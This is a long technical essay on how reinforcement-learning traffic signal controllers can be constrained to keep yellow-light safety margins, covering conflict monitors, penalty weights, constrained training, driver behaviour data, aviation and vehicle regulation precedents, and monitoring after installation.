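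Reno A&E's *MMU-1600G Series Operation Manual* (2015) describes a monitor built to the NEMA standard of 2003. It measures the voltage at the terminals that feed the lamps, so it can catch a bad wire or a failed switch as well as a software error. These are its main checks for ordinary signals:

| Check | What causes a fault |
|---|---|
| Conflict | Conflicting directions have green, yellow or walk at the same time for 0.3 s |
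| Missing signal | A signal shows no color for 0.8 s |
| Double signal | A signal shows two colors at once for 0.6 s |
| Short yellow | The yellow after a green lasts less than 2.7 s, or the signal skips it |
| Short clearance | A conflicting direction gets green, yellow or walk less than 2.7 s after a green ends |

When any of these faults occurs, a relay takes the signal away from the controller. Eberle Design's *MMU2-16LE Series SmartMonitor NEMA TS-2 MMU2 Enhanced Malfunction Management Unit Operations Manual* (2016) explains that the cabinet's wiring should then switch the whole junction to flashing operation. The junction keeps flashing until someone resets the monitor, and cutting the power does not clear the fault. A learned controller could therefore show a 2-second yellow on a real street only once before a technician had to visit.

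The monitor is strong protection because it does not depend on the controller's software, training or reward. But with the standard reaction time and braking rate, its 2.7-second minimum yellow is long enough only at speeds up to about 23 mph. The minimum is probably set slightly below the MUTCD's 3-second guideline so that small timing variations don't shut down a properly set signal. The monitor is designed to detect malfunctions and has no information about speed limits or slopes.

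On a level 45 mph approach, the kinematic equation gives a yellow of 4.3 seconds. Suppose the yellow lasts only 3.0 seconds, and a car is 240 feet from the stop line when the light turns yellow. If the driver keeps going at 45 mph, the light turns red when the car is still 42 feet short of the line. To stop at the line after a 1-second reaction, the driver has to brake at 12.5 ft/s², a quarter harder than the standard rate. The monitor detects a green, a yellow longer than 2.7 seconds and a red, which is a normal sequence, so it will accept this timing at every cycle despite the 86-foot dilemma zone.

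The monitor protects red clearance even less. Its clearance check starts when the green ends, so a 3.0-second yellow satisfies it even if the cross traffic gets a green immediately afterwards.

Technicians can also switch off the yellow check for individual signals by soldering a wire jumper onto a card. Reno A&E intends this mainly for pedestrian signals, which have no yellow. The company recommends testing each monitor at least once a year.

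### Perfect compliance with a poor rule

If one of these layers fails to stop a controller from breaking a rule, another may stop it, but none of them will catch a mistake in the rule itself. If an engineer enters a 3.0-second yellow for the 45 mph approach, the timing software will show it for that long, and a mask or shield that uses the same figure will accept it, as will the monitor. The layers will also miss less obvious errors, such as a yellow based on the speed limit on a road where many drivers exceed it.

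Limits on the yellow also don't determine how many drivers face one, because the controller can still switch more often. The graph guarantees that the controller follows the timing and phase rules the engineers put into it. Müller and Sabatelli write that it guarantees the safety of traffic at the junction, but their own second mask shows that those rules did not cover everything they cared about.

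Designers can add rules as they find problems, and some rules are easy to add. Suppose a signal with two phases needs 5 seconds of yellow and red clearance at each change. Raising the minimum green from 5 seconds to 15 lengthens the shortest possible cycle from 20 seconds to 40, so each approach can have at most 90 yellows an hour instead of 180. But a driver who reaches an empty side street just as the main road turns green then has to wait at least 20 seconds instead of 10.

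The delays measured so far from such rules are small. The second mask at Lemgo added less than a second to the average trip, and standard sequence rules added little travel time in Al Rafi and colleagues' tests. Restrictions can also make training more dependable. At Lemgo, the rewards of the five controllers varied least with both masks in place.

The rules are hard to write because someone has to notice a bad pattern before a mask can forbid it. The researchers at Lemgo could spot the green-red-green loop because it looked odd in the simulation. A pattern that looks ordinary but surprises real drivers would be harder to find in simulation. A narrow rule may also miss patterns similar to the one it bans. For example, forbidding the loop through the all-red phase would not by itself stop the controller from briefly turning only the eastern approach red, if the graph allowed that.

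Some sensible rules cannot be absolute because they conflict with each other. One rule might forbid the controller from ending a green while a car is in the indecision zone, and another from holding a green beyond its maximum. On a busy road with several lanes, the green will sooner or later reach its maximum with a car in the zone, and every available choice will then break a rule. Alshiekh and colleagues' method requires a shield to leave at least one permitted action at every step, so it could not enforce both rules in such traffic. Ordinary detector-based control ends the green at its maximum, even with a car in the zone. A designer who wants to limit how often that happens needs something other than a fixed prohibition, such as a penalty in the reward or a cap on the average number of cars caught in the zone.

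## Can the controller be given the reasons behind the rules?

Engineers can penalize difficult yellows in a learned controller's reward. The reward then falls with delay and with either the number of cars that brake hard or the number in the indecision zone when the yellow begins. Unlike a mask or a shield, a penalty doesn't rule out any action, so the controller may still end the green in front of an approaching car if that saves enough delay.

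Researchers have tried several kinds of penalty. Chen and colleagues list penalties for emergency braking, predicted crash risk and long red lights, which can frustrate drivers into taking risks. The reward in *Distributed traffic light control at uncoupled intersections with real-world topology* (2018) combines delay and waiting time with a penalty for a flickering signal. According to the paper, different reward functions lead to "different, mostly unwanted, policies".

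A penalty for hard braking misses the drivers who don't stop. In McGee and colleagues' field data, 18% of drivers 3 seconds from the stop line stopped, which takes hard braking at most speeds. The other 82% kept going and would have added nothing to the penalty, even if some entered on red. A count of the cars in the indecision zone when the yellow begins includes both groups, because it doesn't depend on what drivers do next.

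If that count uses a zone from 2.5 to 5.5 seconds from the line, a car 5.4 seconds away counts in full and a car 5.6 seconds away doesn't count at all, so a controller could learn to end greens with cars just outside the zone. A graded count would reduce that incentive. The penalty could be proportional to 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of drivers who would stop from a given position. This expression is 1 when drivers split evenly and 0 when they all do the same thing. With the field data, it would be 0.19 for a car 2 seconds away, 0.99 at 4 seconds and 0.12 at 6 seconds.

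### How much delay is a difficult yellow worth?

The designer still has to choose the weight of the penalty, which sets how many seconds of delay count as much as one driver caught in the zone. Suppose a controller could run a junction with any of three timings. The numbers are invented, and the last three columns add the total delay to the weighted number of drivers caught. The controller picks the timing with the lowest sum.

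| Timing | Delay per hour | Drivers caught per hour | Total, weight 10 | Total, weight 100 | Total, weight 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches at once | 10,800 s | 60 | **11,400** | 16,800 | 28,800 |
| Waits briefly for a gap | 11,400 s | 30 | 11,700 | **14,400** | 20,400 |
| Waits longer for a gap | 13,200 s | 20 | 13,400 | 15,200 | **19,200** |

With any weight below 20, the controller switches at once. Between 20 and 180 it waits briefly, and above 180 it waits longer. A designer who raised the weight from 25 to 150 would see no change, but raising it from 15 to 25 would halve the number of drivers caught. Zheng and colleagues found the same kind of sensitivity in real training.

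The thresholds also change with traffic. If twice as many people were waiting on the side street, the brief wait might add 1,200 seconds of delay instead of 600, and the first threshold would rise from 20 to 40. A weight of 30 would then protect drivers at midday but not in the rush hour. Nobody can look up the right weight, because most drivers caught in the zone stop or go through safely, and the harm from the few crashes is hard to average over all of them.

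### Setting a cap and letting training find the weight

Constrained reinforcement learning asks the engineer for a limit instead of a weight. Let π be the controller's decision rule, R(π) the reward it can expect per hour and C(π) the number of drivers it can expect to catch in the indecision zone per hour. The controller should then:

maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here d is the cap, such as 25 drivers an hour. To measure C, the software adds up the cars between 2.5 and 5.5 seconds from the line each time a yellow begins.

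A common way to solve this problem is to turn the cap back into a penalty whose weight can change during training. The combined objective is called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The weight λ, called the multiplier, is never negative. Training alternates between two steps. The controller improves its decision rule for the current λ, and then the software compares the number of drivers caught with the cap and adjusts the multiplier:

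λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

The step size η sets how fast λ changes. If the controller catches too many drivers, the penalty for each one rises. If it stays below the cap, the penalty falls, eventually to zero.

In the example, let the reward be the negative of the delay, the cap 25 drivers an hour and the step size 1. Training starts with λ at zero, so the controller switches at once and catches 60 drivers. That is 35 over the cap, so λ rises to 35. The controller now waits briefly for gaps and catches 30, so λ rises by 5 each round until it reaches 180. Just above 180, the controller waits longer and catches 20, which brings λ back down. The controller then alternates between the shorter and longer waits. An even split between them averages 25 drivers caught and 12,300 seconds of delay.

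The agency can read from the final multiplier that, near this cap, protecting one more driver takes 180 seconds of other people's time. If the agency found this too much, it could raise the cap to 30 and save 900 seconds an hour. That decision is easier to defend in public than a weight someone chose because the training runs looked good.

The example also shows that only the average meets the cap, so an engineer who saved the controller at the wrong moment could install one that catches 30 drivers an hour. The finished controller therefore needs its own test against the cap. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet applied constrained methods to traffic signals, but they expected these methods to give firmer guarantees than ad hoc penalties.

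### An average says little about one driver

A cap on the hourly total can leave some drivers at high risk. Suppose 540 cars an hour use the main road, 60 use the side street, and the cap is 20. The controller could catch 8 drivers on the main road and 12 on the side street, which gives each main-road driver a 1.5% chance of being caught and each side-street driver a 20% chance. The same cap would hardly constrain the controller at night, when it could catch a third of drivers and still comply if only 60 cars an hour used both roads combined.

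A limit on each driver's chance of being caught would fix this. The engineer could require that no more than 1 in 30 drivers on any approach meet the yellow in the zone, which allows 18 an hour on the main road and 2 on the side street. Each approach would have its own constraint and multiplier. Separate limits for trucks and for different times of day would work the same way.

Even then, the limit is an average over the drivers on an approach. It can't be adjusted for people who react slowly, because a roadside sensor can measure a truck's length but not a driver's reaction time. The engineer could instead calculate the zone for a cautious driver. In the field study, only about 15% of stopping drivers took longer than 1.33 seconds to react, and only about 15% braked more gently than 7.3 ft/s². With those two values, the stopping distance at 45 mph is 386 feet instead of 284. The controller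 would then find fewer gaps and cause more delay.

### A limit on the indecision zone in ordinary controllers

Engineers have already used such a limit on real roads without a learning algorithm. The Federal Highway Administration's *Field Evaluation of Detection-Control System* (2015) describes a controller for isolated junctions with high-speed traffic. Pairs of detectors 700 to 1,000 feet before the junction measure each vehicle's speed and length, and the software predicts when the vehicle will enter and leave the indecision zone.

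At first, the controller ends the green only when the zone is empty in every lane. If that doesn't happen, it relaxes the rule and accepts up to one car per lane, but still no trucks. It weighs the cars in the zone against the delay to people waiting on other approaches. When the green reaches its maximum length, the controller ends it even if there are vehicles in the zone. The order in which the controller relaxes the rule is explicit, so an engineer can read and change it.

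The evaluation covered eight sites in four states. After allowing for differences in traffic, the researchers found 73% fewer vehicles in the zone and 82% fewer red-light violations than before. Rear-end and angle crashes together fell by 9%, but there were so few crashes that the result is consistent with anything from a 39% fall to a 20% rise. Total crashes did not change. The institute that developed the system also evaluated it, which is another reason for some caution.

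An earlier evaluation at five Texas junctions found 14% less delay on the approaches the system controlled. So a strict limit need not add delay if the controller replaces one that detects less. Ordinary detectors hold the green for vehicles in a stretch of road chosen for one design speed, while this system tracks each vehicle and can end the green as soon as the last one has cleared its own zone.

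The U.S. Department of Transportation (2025) reports a smaller gain from another system tested in Maryland, which cut the number of vehicles per hour in the zone by 18%. The two results have different starting points, so we can't tell from them which system is better. Both tests show that agencies can already measure the quantity that the cap would limit.

### What the controller has to see

A controller can apply a limit on the indecision zone only if it can calculate where the zone is for each car, which depends on the car's speed. At 340 feet from the line, a car going 45 mph is 5.2 seconds away and inside the zone, while a car going 35 mph is 6.6 seconds away and outside it. Yet in the research that Chen and colleagues reviewed, queue length made up 38% of the information given to controllers, and the positions and speeds of vehicles only about 6% each.

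The sensors also need enough range. In *Using a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent for Traffic Signal Control*, Genders and Razavi gave their controller the position and speed of every car within 75 metres of the stop line. At 45 mph that covers the last 3.7 seconds of the approach, which leaves out at least the farthest third of the zone. Chen and colleagues add that video detectors are less accurate at night and on fast roads, where the zone is longest.

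Position reports from cars could help, but only some cars send them. If a quarter of cars report and the controller counts 20 of them in the zone in an hour, the true number of cars is probably about 80. It could be higher, because a controller trained on this count learns to avoid only the cars that report.

Better information doesn't guarantee a long enough yellow light, either. The learned controller in *CVLight* (2021) uses data from connected vehicles, but its simulated signal shows yellow for only 1 second, followed by 2 seconds of red clearance. At any speed, a driver who takes a second to react would not have started braking before the light turned red.

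### Drivers to learn from

A learned controller also needs simulated drivers who vary as real drivers do. The simplest improvement on SUMO's default is to draw a reaction time and a braking rate for each car from the field data. But McGee and colleagues could measure these only for drivers who stopped, so the simulated population would include too few people who react slowly or dislike braking.

It is safer to model the driver's decision to stop or go first, and the braking second. *Driver Behavior Estimation at Signalized Intersections Using a Physics-Constrained Decision-Conditioned Autoregressive Transformer* (Khoshkdahan, Laskov and Vinel, 2026) does this with data from 30 people who drove a real car toward a portable traffic light at 40 to 70 km/h. The light turned yellow when the car was 12 to 79 metres away. The researchers recorded 449 runs with satellite positioning accurate to centimetres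 and asked drivers to rate the comfort of each stop.

The best single predictor of whether a driver stopped was the required deceleration, v²/2D, where v is the speed and D the distance to the light. Drivers were most divided when it was between about 2 and 4 m/s². This measure leaves out the reaction time, so it is lower than the braking rate in the kinematic equation. At 50 km/h, the standard driver's stopping distance of 45.5 metres corresponds to 2.1 m/s², at the lower edge of that range. Drivers therefore hesitate at about the point where, according to the equation, stopping becomes uncomfortable.

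But they did not apply a fixed limit. From farther away, they switched from stopping to going at 3 to 4 m/s², and from nearby at 2 to 3 m/s². Comfort fell steadily as braking got harder. In runs where the researchers told people to stop regardless, each extra 1 m/s² lowered the comfort rating by about half a point on a five-point scale. A training simulator could use this relationship to include discomfort in the reward, instead of giving no penalty to stops below some threshold.

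The researchers published their data and code, so others can build on them. But all 30 people drove the same car in daylight on an empty road, with no car close behind to influence their decisions, and they knew the experiment was about the light.

Individual drivers' behavior is much harder to predict than average behavior. Wei, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA-DZ*, trained a program on 961 approaches by 20 people in a driving simulator. The program uses data from the last three seconds before the light turns yellow and a profile of the driver that an AI model writes from earlier trips. It correctly predicted 93% of decisions on approaches not used in training, compared with 87% for a simpler program without profiles.

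Accuracy averaged 90% in tests on a driver left out of training, but it was only 66% for the worst case, a driver who stopped about as often as they kept going. A program trained only in the simulator was right on 85% of 172 approaches by six people in a real car. A signal would also have no profile for most of the drivers approaching it, and collecting one would mean tracking them.

When training a controller, including the whole range of people may matter more than predicting each person. A designer could train the controller on many populations of simulated drivers, then test it on populations not used in training, including a slow one. If the number of drivers caught or braking hard rises sharply in that test, the controller has overfitted to the driver model.

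### Letting the yellow and red respond to cars

So far the length of the yellow light has stayed fixed. In 2016, Genders and Razavi proposed, but did not test, letting a learned controller set it too. They described a car that speeds up at the yellow instead of slowing down, and suggested extending the yellow until every car has either cleared the junction or begun to brake.

The proposed yellow extension needs a maximum, because in steady traffic new cars keep arriving and some would enter during it. The suggested reward is also risky because it would be high when cars are slowing down and the junction is empty. A controller could achieve that by showing yellow to cars that would otherwise have passed on green.

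*Smarter and Safer Traffic Signal Controlling via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2020) includes the yellow light among the controller's actions. Its penalty for emergency braking is only as realistic as the simulated drivers.

The larger problem with varying the length of the yellow is that drivers decide whether to stop partly from habit. Someone who has often had 5 seconds at a junction may go through from a distance where 4 seconds is too short. The American ban on varying the yellow from cycle to cycle lets drivers rely on that habit, but a controller cannot learn the ban's value if its training doesn't include drivers' habits.

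Queensland's Hold the Red system extends the red clearance when it predicts that a driver will run the red light. This avoids most of the difficulty, because the extension happens after the driver has decided. *Dynamic All-Red Extension* (Simpson, 2021) describes similar systems that North Carolina has used at selected rural signals since 2011. If two cars an hour run the red on an approach and each triggers a 2-second extension, the junction loses only 4 seconds an hour. Adding the same 2 seconds to every red clearance would lose 80 seconds an hour at 40 signal changes an hour. Even with three false alarms for each real one, the triggered extensions would take only 16.

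The extension does not help a driver who brakes too hard, and it cannot prevent a rear-end crash. It works best as a backup to a yellow light that is already long enough.

### Could automated cars make the margin smaller?

Some yellow time is wasted. On a single lane with 600 cars an hour arriving at random, about 40% of yellows begin with no car within 5.5 seconds of the stop line, so nobody needs the warning. A controller that could detect this might switch to red almost immediately. With four such lanes, the share drops below 3%. Most of the waste is at quiet junctions, where eliminating it would gain the least.

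Automated cars are a stronger reason to shorten the yellow. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) contrasts their uniform decision rules with the randomness of human drivers. If every car at a given speed and distance did the same thing, the indecision zone would disappear, and the reaction time could shrink to the delay of the sensors and brakes.

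The braking term would shrink less, because people still sit in the car. At 45 mph, an automated car that responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at the standard 10 ft/s² needs a yellow of 3.5 seconds, compared with 4.3 for the standard driver. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite research in which passengers tolerated braking at about 3.5 m/s² (11.5 ft/s²), which would shorten the yellow to 3.1 seconds. A much shorter yellow would require braking hard enough at ordinary red lights to throw passengers forward against their belts.

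But everyone on the approach sees the same light. Suppose nine cars in ten are automated and the city shortens the yellow to 3.1 seconds, which saves 1.2 seconds per change by removing human drivers' margin. A human driver at 45 mph then has a dilemma zone of about 79 feet. With 600 cars an hour in a lane and 40 yellows an hour, nearly one human driver an hour would be inside that zone when the light changed, and would have no good choice.

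Radio messages could give automated cars most of the benefit without changing the lamp. The signal could announce the end of the green several seconds ahead, so an automated car could start slowing before the yellow appeared. Human drivers would still get the full yellow interval.

Drivers might use such messages too, with mixed results. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do the drivers react to different C-V2X-based communication conditions*, tested 62 people in a simulator that showed a countdown to the end of green inside the car. With a working countdown, drivers were generally less inclined to go through, and the share who ran the red fell by 3.44%. When the display showed that the service was unavailable, they were more inclined to go through than with no system. The finding on red-light running is only descriptive, but the finding on unavailable service matters because a yellow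 shortened on the assumption that the messages arrive would be most dangerous when they fail. Ye and colleagues also cite an estimate that only 80% of American signals will be able to communicate with cars by 2040.

Any scheme that calculates the margin from a model carries a further risk. A fixed yellow with some slack absorbs errors in the assumed reaction time or braking rate. An optimizer removes slack wherever the model predicts that it is safe, including where the model is wrong. If rain adds half a second to reaction times and the controller's model omits this delay, a yellow trimmed to the exact minimum at 45 mph leaves a dilemma zone of 33 feet.

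### Inferring the reasons from existing signals

All these methods need someone to say what the margin is for. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) suggests that a machine might work some of this out itself. In the main example, a robot enters a room where people have been living and finds a fragile vase intact in the middle of the floor. The vase would probably be broken if nobody had minded breaking it, so people must have been walking around it. The robot infers that it should do the same, although its instructions don't mention vases. Formally, it estimates which rewards would have led people to leave the room as it is.

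Yellow lights look like a promising case. Each one causes delay, and if people cared only about delay, they would have removed yellow lights long ago. The braking rate and reaction time assumed for human drivers can also be worked out from the length of the yellows. Under the kinematic equation, the yellow lasts 3.57 seconds on a level 35 mph road and 4.30 seconds on a level 45 mph road. If yellow time is plotted against speed, the slope of the line through these two points gives a braking rate of 10 ft/s², and the intercept gives a reaction time of 1 second.

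The same calculation would give wrong results with real yellow-light times. Maryland's yellows, which include a speed allowance and rounding, last 4.0 seconds at 35 mph and 5.0 seconds at 45 mph. A machine would infer from them that drivers react in half a second and brake at 7.3 ft/s². Britain's yellow lasts 3 seconds at every speed, which would imply that drivers take 3 seconds to react and then stop instantly.

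To do better, the machine would need a model of how the signals came to be as they are, including the rounding rules, the state laws and the engineers' other options. Shah and colleagues tested their method in small simulated worlds whose rules the robot already knew. In traffic engineering, much of the history behind the signals is missing or was never written down. Du and colleagues similarly object that learning a safety reward from examples would take a very large amount of data to cover the situations that matter.

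Existing practice also contains mistakes. A machine that took the short yellow lights of 1960 Detroit as evidence of what people wanted would have inferred that they didn't mind a dilemma zone. The intact vase is good evidence because breaking it would be obvious and permanent, but a yellow light that is half a second too short can go unnoticed for decades.

Inference may still help identify questions to ask. If a controller's training shows that it could greatly reduce delay by changing a setting engineers have left alone for years, that setting probably protects something, and the software could flag it for a person to explain before the controller changes it. For values that now rest on judgment, such as the yellow and red clearance times, Chen and colleagues suggest a more direct method, which is to ask the people affected to compare alternatives and learn their preferences from the answers.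 Drivers, pedestrians and engineers could say how much waiting they would accept for an easier stop, which can't be learned from a reward for low delay or the length of an existing yellow.

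## What would a standard have to state for a learned controller to follow it?

Engineers can pass on the reasons behind a yellow light only if someone has written them down. Two cases from outside traffic signals suggest that the written reasons should be specific enough to test. When Boeing certified the 737 MAX, it assumed that pilots would respond to a fault at once, and its tests did not properly check this. A United Nations regulation on automated driving gives numbers for a careful driver's reaction time and braking, so researchers could test those numbers and find flaws in them.

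### An assumption about pilots

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, a surface on the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False sensor readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. MCAS was automatic but not learned, and on both flights it followed the rules engineers had written for it.

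According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize an unwanted stabilizer movement and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls and would follow memorized procedures. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing relied on them to class unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic".

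Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. The tests left out the other effects of a faulty sensor, which include shaking of the captain's control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots on the accident flights faced all of these effects at once. The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements in about six minutes before losing control. The Ethiopian crew cut power to the stabilizer motor, but the aircraft was still badly out of balance, and they apparently switched the power back on shortly before the crash.

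The NTSB report describes the assumed response only as "immediate". According to a later report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. The staff report is partisan, but the test pilot's response time comes from Boeing's own records. The first nose-down movement on the Lion Air flight lasted 10 seconds, so a pilot who responded in four would have interrupted it before it was half complete.

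Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* notes that the four-second assumption followed accepted FAA standards, and that later analyses called for more real-world data to support it. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider how every alert that might accompany a fault would affect pilots, and change designs, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It also asked the FAA to develop, and then require, methods for validating such assumptions. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry had pointed out the lack of good methods.

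Reviewing an assumption when the design changes may not be enough. Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, had pilots reassess the hazard in a simulator, and kept the same classification. A signal engineer could repeat this mistake by checking drivers' reaction times at an ordinary signal and assuming they hold at one with an unfamiliar phase order.

### A careful driver written out in numbers

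*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. These systems must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To judge what is preventable, the regulation refers to the simulated performance of a "competent and careful" human driver, and provides two models of such a driver. The table compares them with the driver assumed in timing American yellow lights.

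| Assumed driver | Reaction time | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| American yellow light | 1.0 s | 3.05 m/s² |
| Regulation 157, first model | 0.4 s to judge the risk, then 0.75 s | 7.6 m/s² |
| Regulation 157, second model | 0.75 s | Up to 4 m/s², or 6 m/s² if a crash is imminent |

The braking rates differ because the yellow light allows for comfortable braking, while the first model brakes to avoid a crash. If a controller used the first model's values to time a yellow light for traffic at 45 mph, it would get about 2.5 seconds instead of 4.3. A standard therefore has to state what its reaction time and braking rate are for, as well as their values.

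When another car starts to move into the lane ahead, the first model does nothing until that car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane, then waits 1.15 seconds. It brakes only if the two cars would collide within 2 seconds at their current speeds. The wait is the same however fast the other car moves sideways. During the wait, a car moving sideways at 0.5 metres per second travels about 0.6 metres, and one moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 1.7 metres, about half the width of a lane.

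*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. In each, a car had cut in and the driver behind had braked in time. The researchers removed the driver's braking from the recorded data and let each model respond instead.

The first model usually braked later than the human, by a median of 0.5 seconds, and crashed in three of the events, all with the other car moving sideways fairly fast. The second model avoided every crash but braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier than the human, and once reacted to a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model is not the careful driver it should represent and that the second seems overly careful. An approval test could pass an unsafe system if it were based on the first model,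 or require more than a careful human can do if it were based on the second.

The sample is small, and two thirds of the drivers were under 35. It also excludes drivers who crashed, though only three of the 685 events it was drawn from were crashes. Still, a model of a careful driver should not crash where ordinary drivers avoided crashing. Olleja and colleagues point out that the regulation gives no source or rationale for the first model's values. Publishing the values made this criticism possible, but without the evidence behind them, an outsider can't easily tell when the values should change.

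The UN has since taken a broader approach. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that it adopted rules for fully driverless systems in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which summarizes draft guidance for those rules, treats the careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it and choose suitable data on real drivers, and no single method would count as best. This leaves room for better driver models but makes manufacturers' claims harder to compare. A yellow light still needs a definite duration, so a signal standard would need to state both the duration and the argument for it.

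### What an explicit margin would contain

A margin would be made explicit by a short record alongside the number in the timing plan. The record would give the value, its purpose, the formula and inputs, and the share of drivers it covers. It would also state when the value stops being valid and which measurements would show that a controller is using up the margin.

The table gives an example for one level approach with an 85th-percentile speed of 45 mph. The yellow time comes from the equation, and the driver data come from the field study by McGee and colleagues. The limits are invented, and an engineer would have to choose actual ones for the site.

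| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | A driver can either stop comfortably or enter before red |
| Value | 4.3 s of yellow in every cycle |
| Formula | Y = t + v/(2a) |
| Inputs | t = 1.0 s, a = 10 ft/s², v = 66 ft/s |
| Drivers covered | At 45 mph, a little over half of those who stopped in the field study |
| Evidence | Roadside video on dry roads, 2009–2010; no data on the reaction or braking of drivers who went through |
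| Valid until | 85th-percentile speed exceeds 47 mph, heavy vehicles exceed 15% of traffic, the phase order or control software changes, or five years pass |
| Related limits | Minimum green of 15 s; at most 50 yellows an hour |
| Signs of erosion | More red-light entries, more hard braking, or more yellows an hour than under the old plan |

The figure for drivers covered is a rough estimate. It could be higher for all traffic, because most cars travel slower than 45 mph, or lower, because the field study could not measure the drivers who went through. A record that states this uncertainty is more useful than one that gives a precise but unsupported percentage.

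A learned controller would use each field differently. The signal software would fix the yellow at 4.3 seconds, and an action mask could enforce the minimum green and the cap on yellows. Training could constrain the number of drivers who brake hard. If a condition for validity fails, the controller should alert an engineer rather than recalculate the yellow itself, because the MUTCD bars changes from cycle to cycle and the new conditions may affect more than one input. For example, if heavy vehicles exceeded 15% of traffic, the engineer might follow Maryland's practice of assuming a deceleration of 8 ft/s², which gives a yellow of 5.1 seconds.

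### Who could require the record

A future edition of the MUTCD could require agencies to document the inputs and conditions behind each duration. The current edition requires only that agencies use "engineering practices", but ITE already urges engineers to document their choices. Equipment standards could define a common digital format so the controller receives the inputs and conditions along with the duration.

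A city could act sooner by putting the record in a purchasing contract. United Nations Regulation 157 offers a model for this too. It requires manufacturers to list every input to the driving system and every output it controls, with the range of control over each. If the system goes on learning, they must also document how it processes data. Authorities must keep the main documents for at least 10 years after production ends. For a traffic signal, such a list would show whether the controller can change the yellow or red clearance. The city could also ask for the reaction times and braking rates of the simulated drivers used in training, and for test results with slower drivers.

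The engineer who approves a timing plan could insist on the record as well. An ordinary plan is a list of numbers that the engineer can check one by one. A learned controller may produce a different green time in every cycle, so the engineer has to approve limits and a particular version of the software. Chen and colleagues expect jurisdictions to distrust learned controllers unless assured that the controllers comply with standards such as minimum green times. They also want the people responsible to be able to audit and adjust the signal plans. If the supplier retrains the controller, the approval should lapse until the engineer reviews the record again.

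### Traffic signals under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. In published examples based on its draft guidelines, the European Commission considers that an AI system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly has a direct impact on road safety, but that a system that analyzes traffic flow without directly triggering any change does not.

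A learned controller that operates a signal would therefore probably count as high-risk, while a program that only suggests timings to an engineer probably would not. The guidelines are still drafts, so neither conclusion is certain.

The EU AI Act's Annex III duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act the month before. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the amendment as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. The European Parliament gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products as a safety component and covered by the EU's product safety laws.

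The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* dates the change to 2 August 2028 and places it in a new Article 6(1a). Article 6(1) covers AI in regulated products, so the change may not affect traffic management, but a city buying a controller would need legal advice on this.

The Act's general duties include risk management, technical documentation and monitoring after sale, but they do not specify how many drivers a yellow should cover. The European Commission says road traffic has the high-risk label because a failure or malfunction could cause harm. But a controller that catches more drivers in the indecision zone to reduce delay may be working as its designers intended. A margin record would help suppliers and regulators look for harm of this kind as well as harm from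 malfunctions.

### Monitoring after installation

The new UN rules on driverless cars require manufacturers to monitor and report performance after deployment (UN News, 2026). According to a GlobalAutoRegs meeting summary, the rules rely more on this monitoring and the manufacturer's documented safety argument than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Signal agencies could do something similar, starting with counts under the old timing plan.

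Three measures would cover most of the ways a controller can use up the margin: the number of yellows an hour, the number of vehicles that enter on red, and how hard drivers brake when they stop. The first comes straight from the controller's log, so an engineer can check it on the first day. Cameras or radar can measure the other two. At 40 to 50 mph, about 15% of the drivers who stopped in the field study braked harder than 13 ft/s². If that share rose to 25% at a junction, the controller would probably be ending greens at worse moments, even if red-light entries stayed the same.

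A city needs to compare the counts with those from similar junctions that keep their old timing. Otherwise it might blame the new controller for a rise that happened everywhere, like the one on the unchanged approaches in the Texas study.

Suppose two approaches each have two red-light entries an hour, and the city counts them for 12 hours a day. In four weeks it would record about 672 on each approach. It then installs the learned controller at one approach, counts entries at both for another four weeks, and returns to the old plan if entries at that approach rise by more than 20% relative to the other. If entries occur independently and the controller has no effect, the city would still return to the old plan about 1% of the time by chance. If the controller truly raised entries by 20%, the city would return to the old plan only about half the time, and if it raised them by 30%, more than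 80% of the time. Real traffic varies more than this calculation assumes, so a city should use several comparison junctions.

Some limits can be checked without statistics, such as a cap on yellows per hour. If the controller exceeds that cap, the signal cabinet could automatically switch back to the old timing plan, provided the plan is still stored there. An engineer should review the noisier measures before deciding whether to switch back. The city should also repeat the counts after six months or a year, because drivers adapt to new timings.

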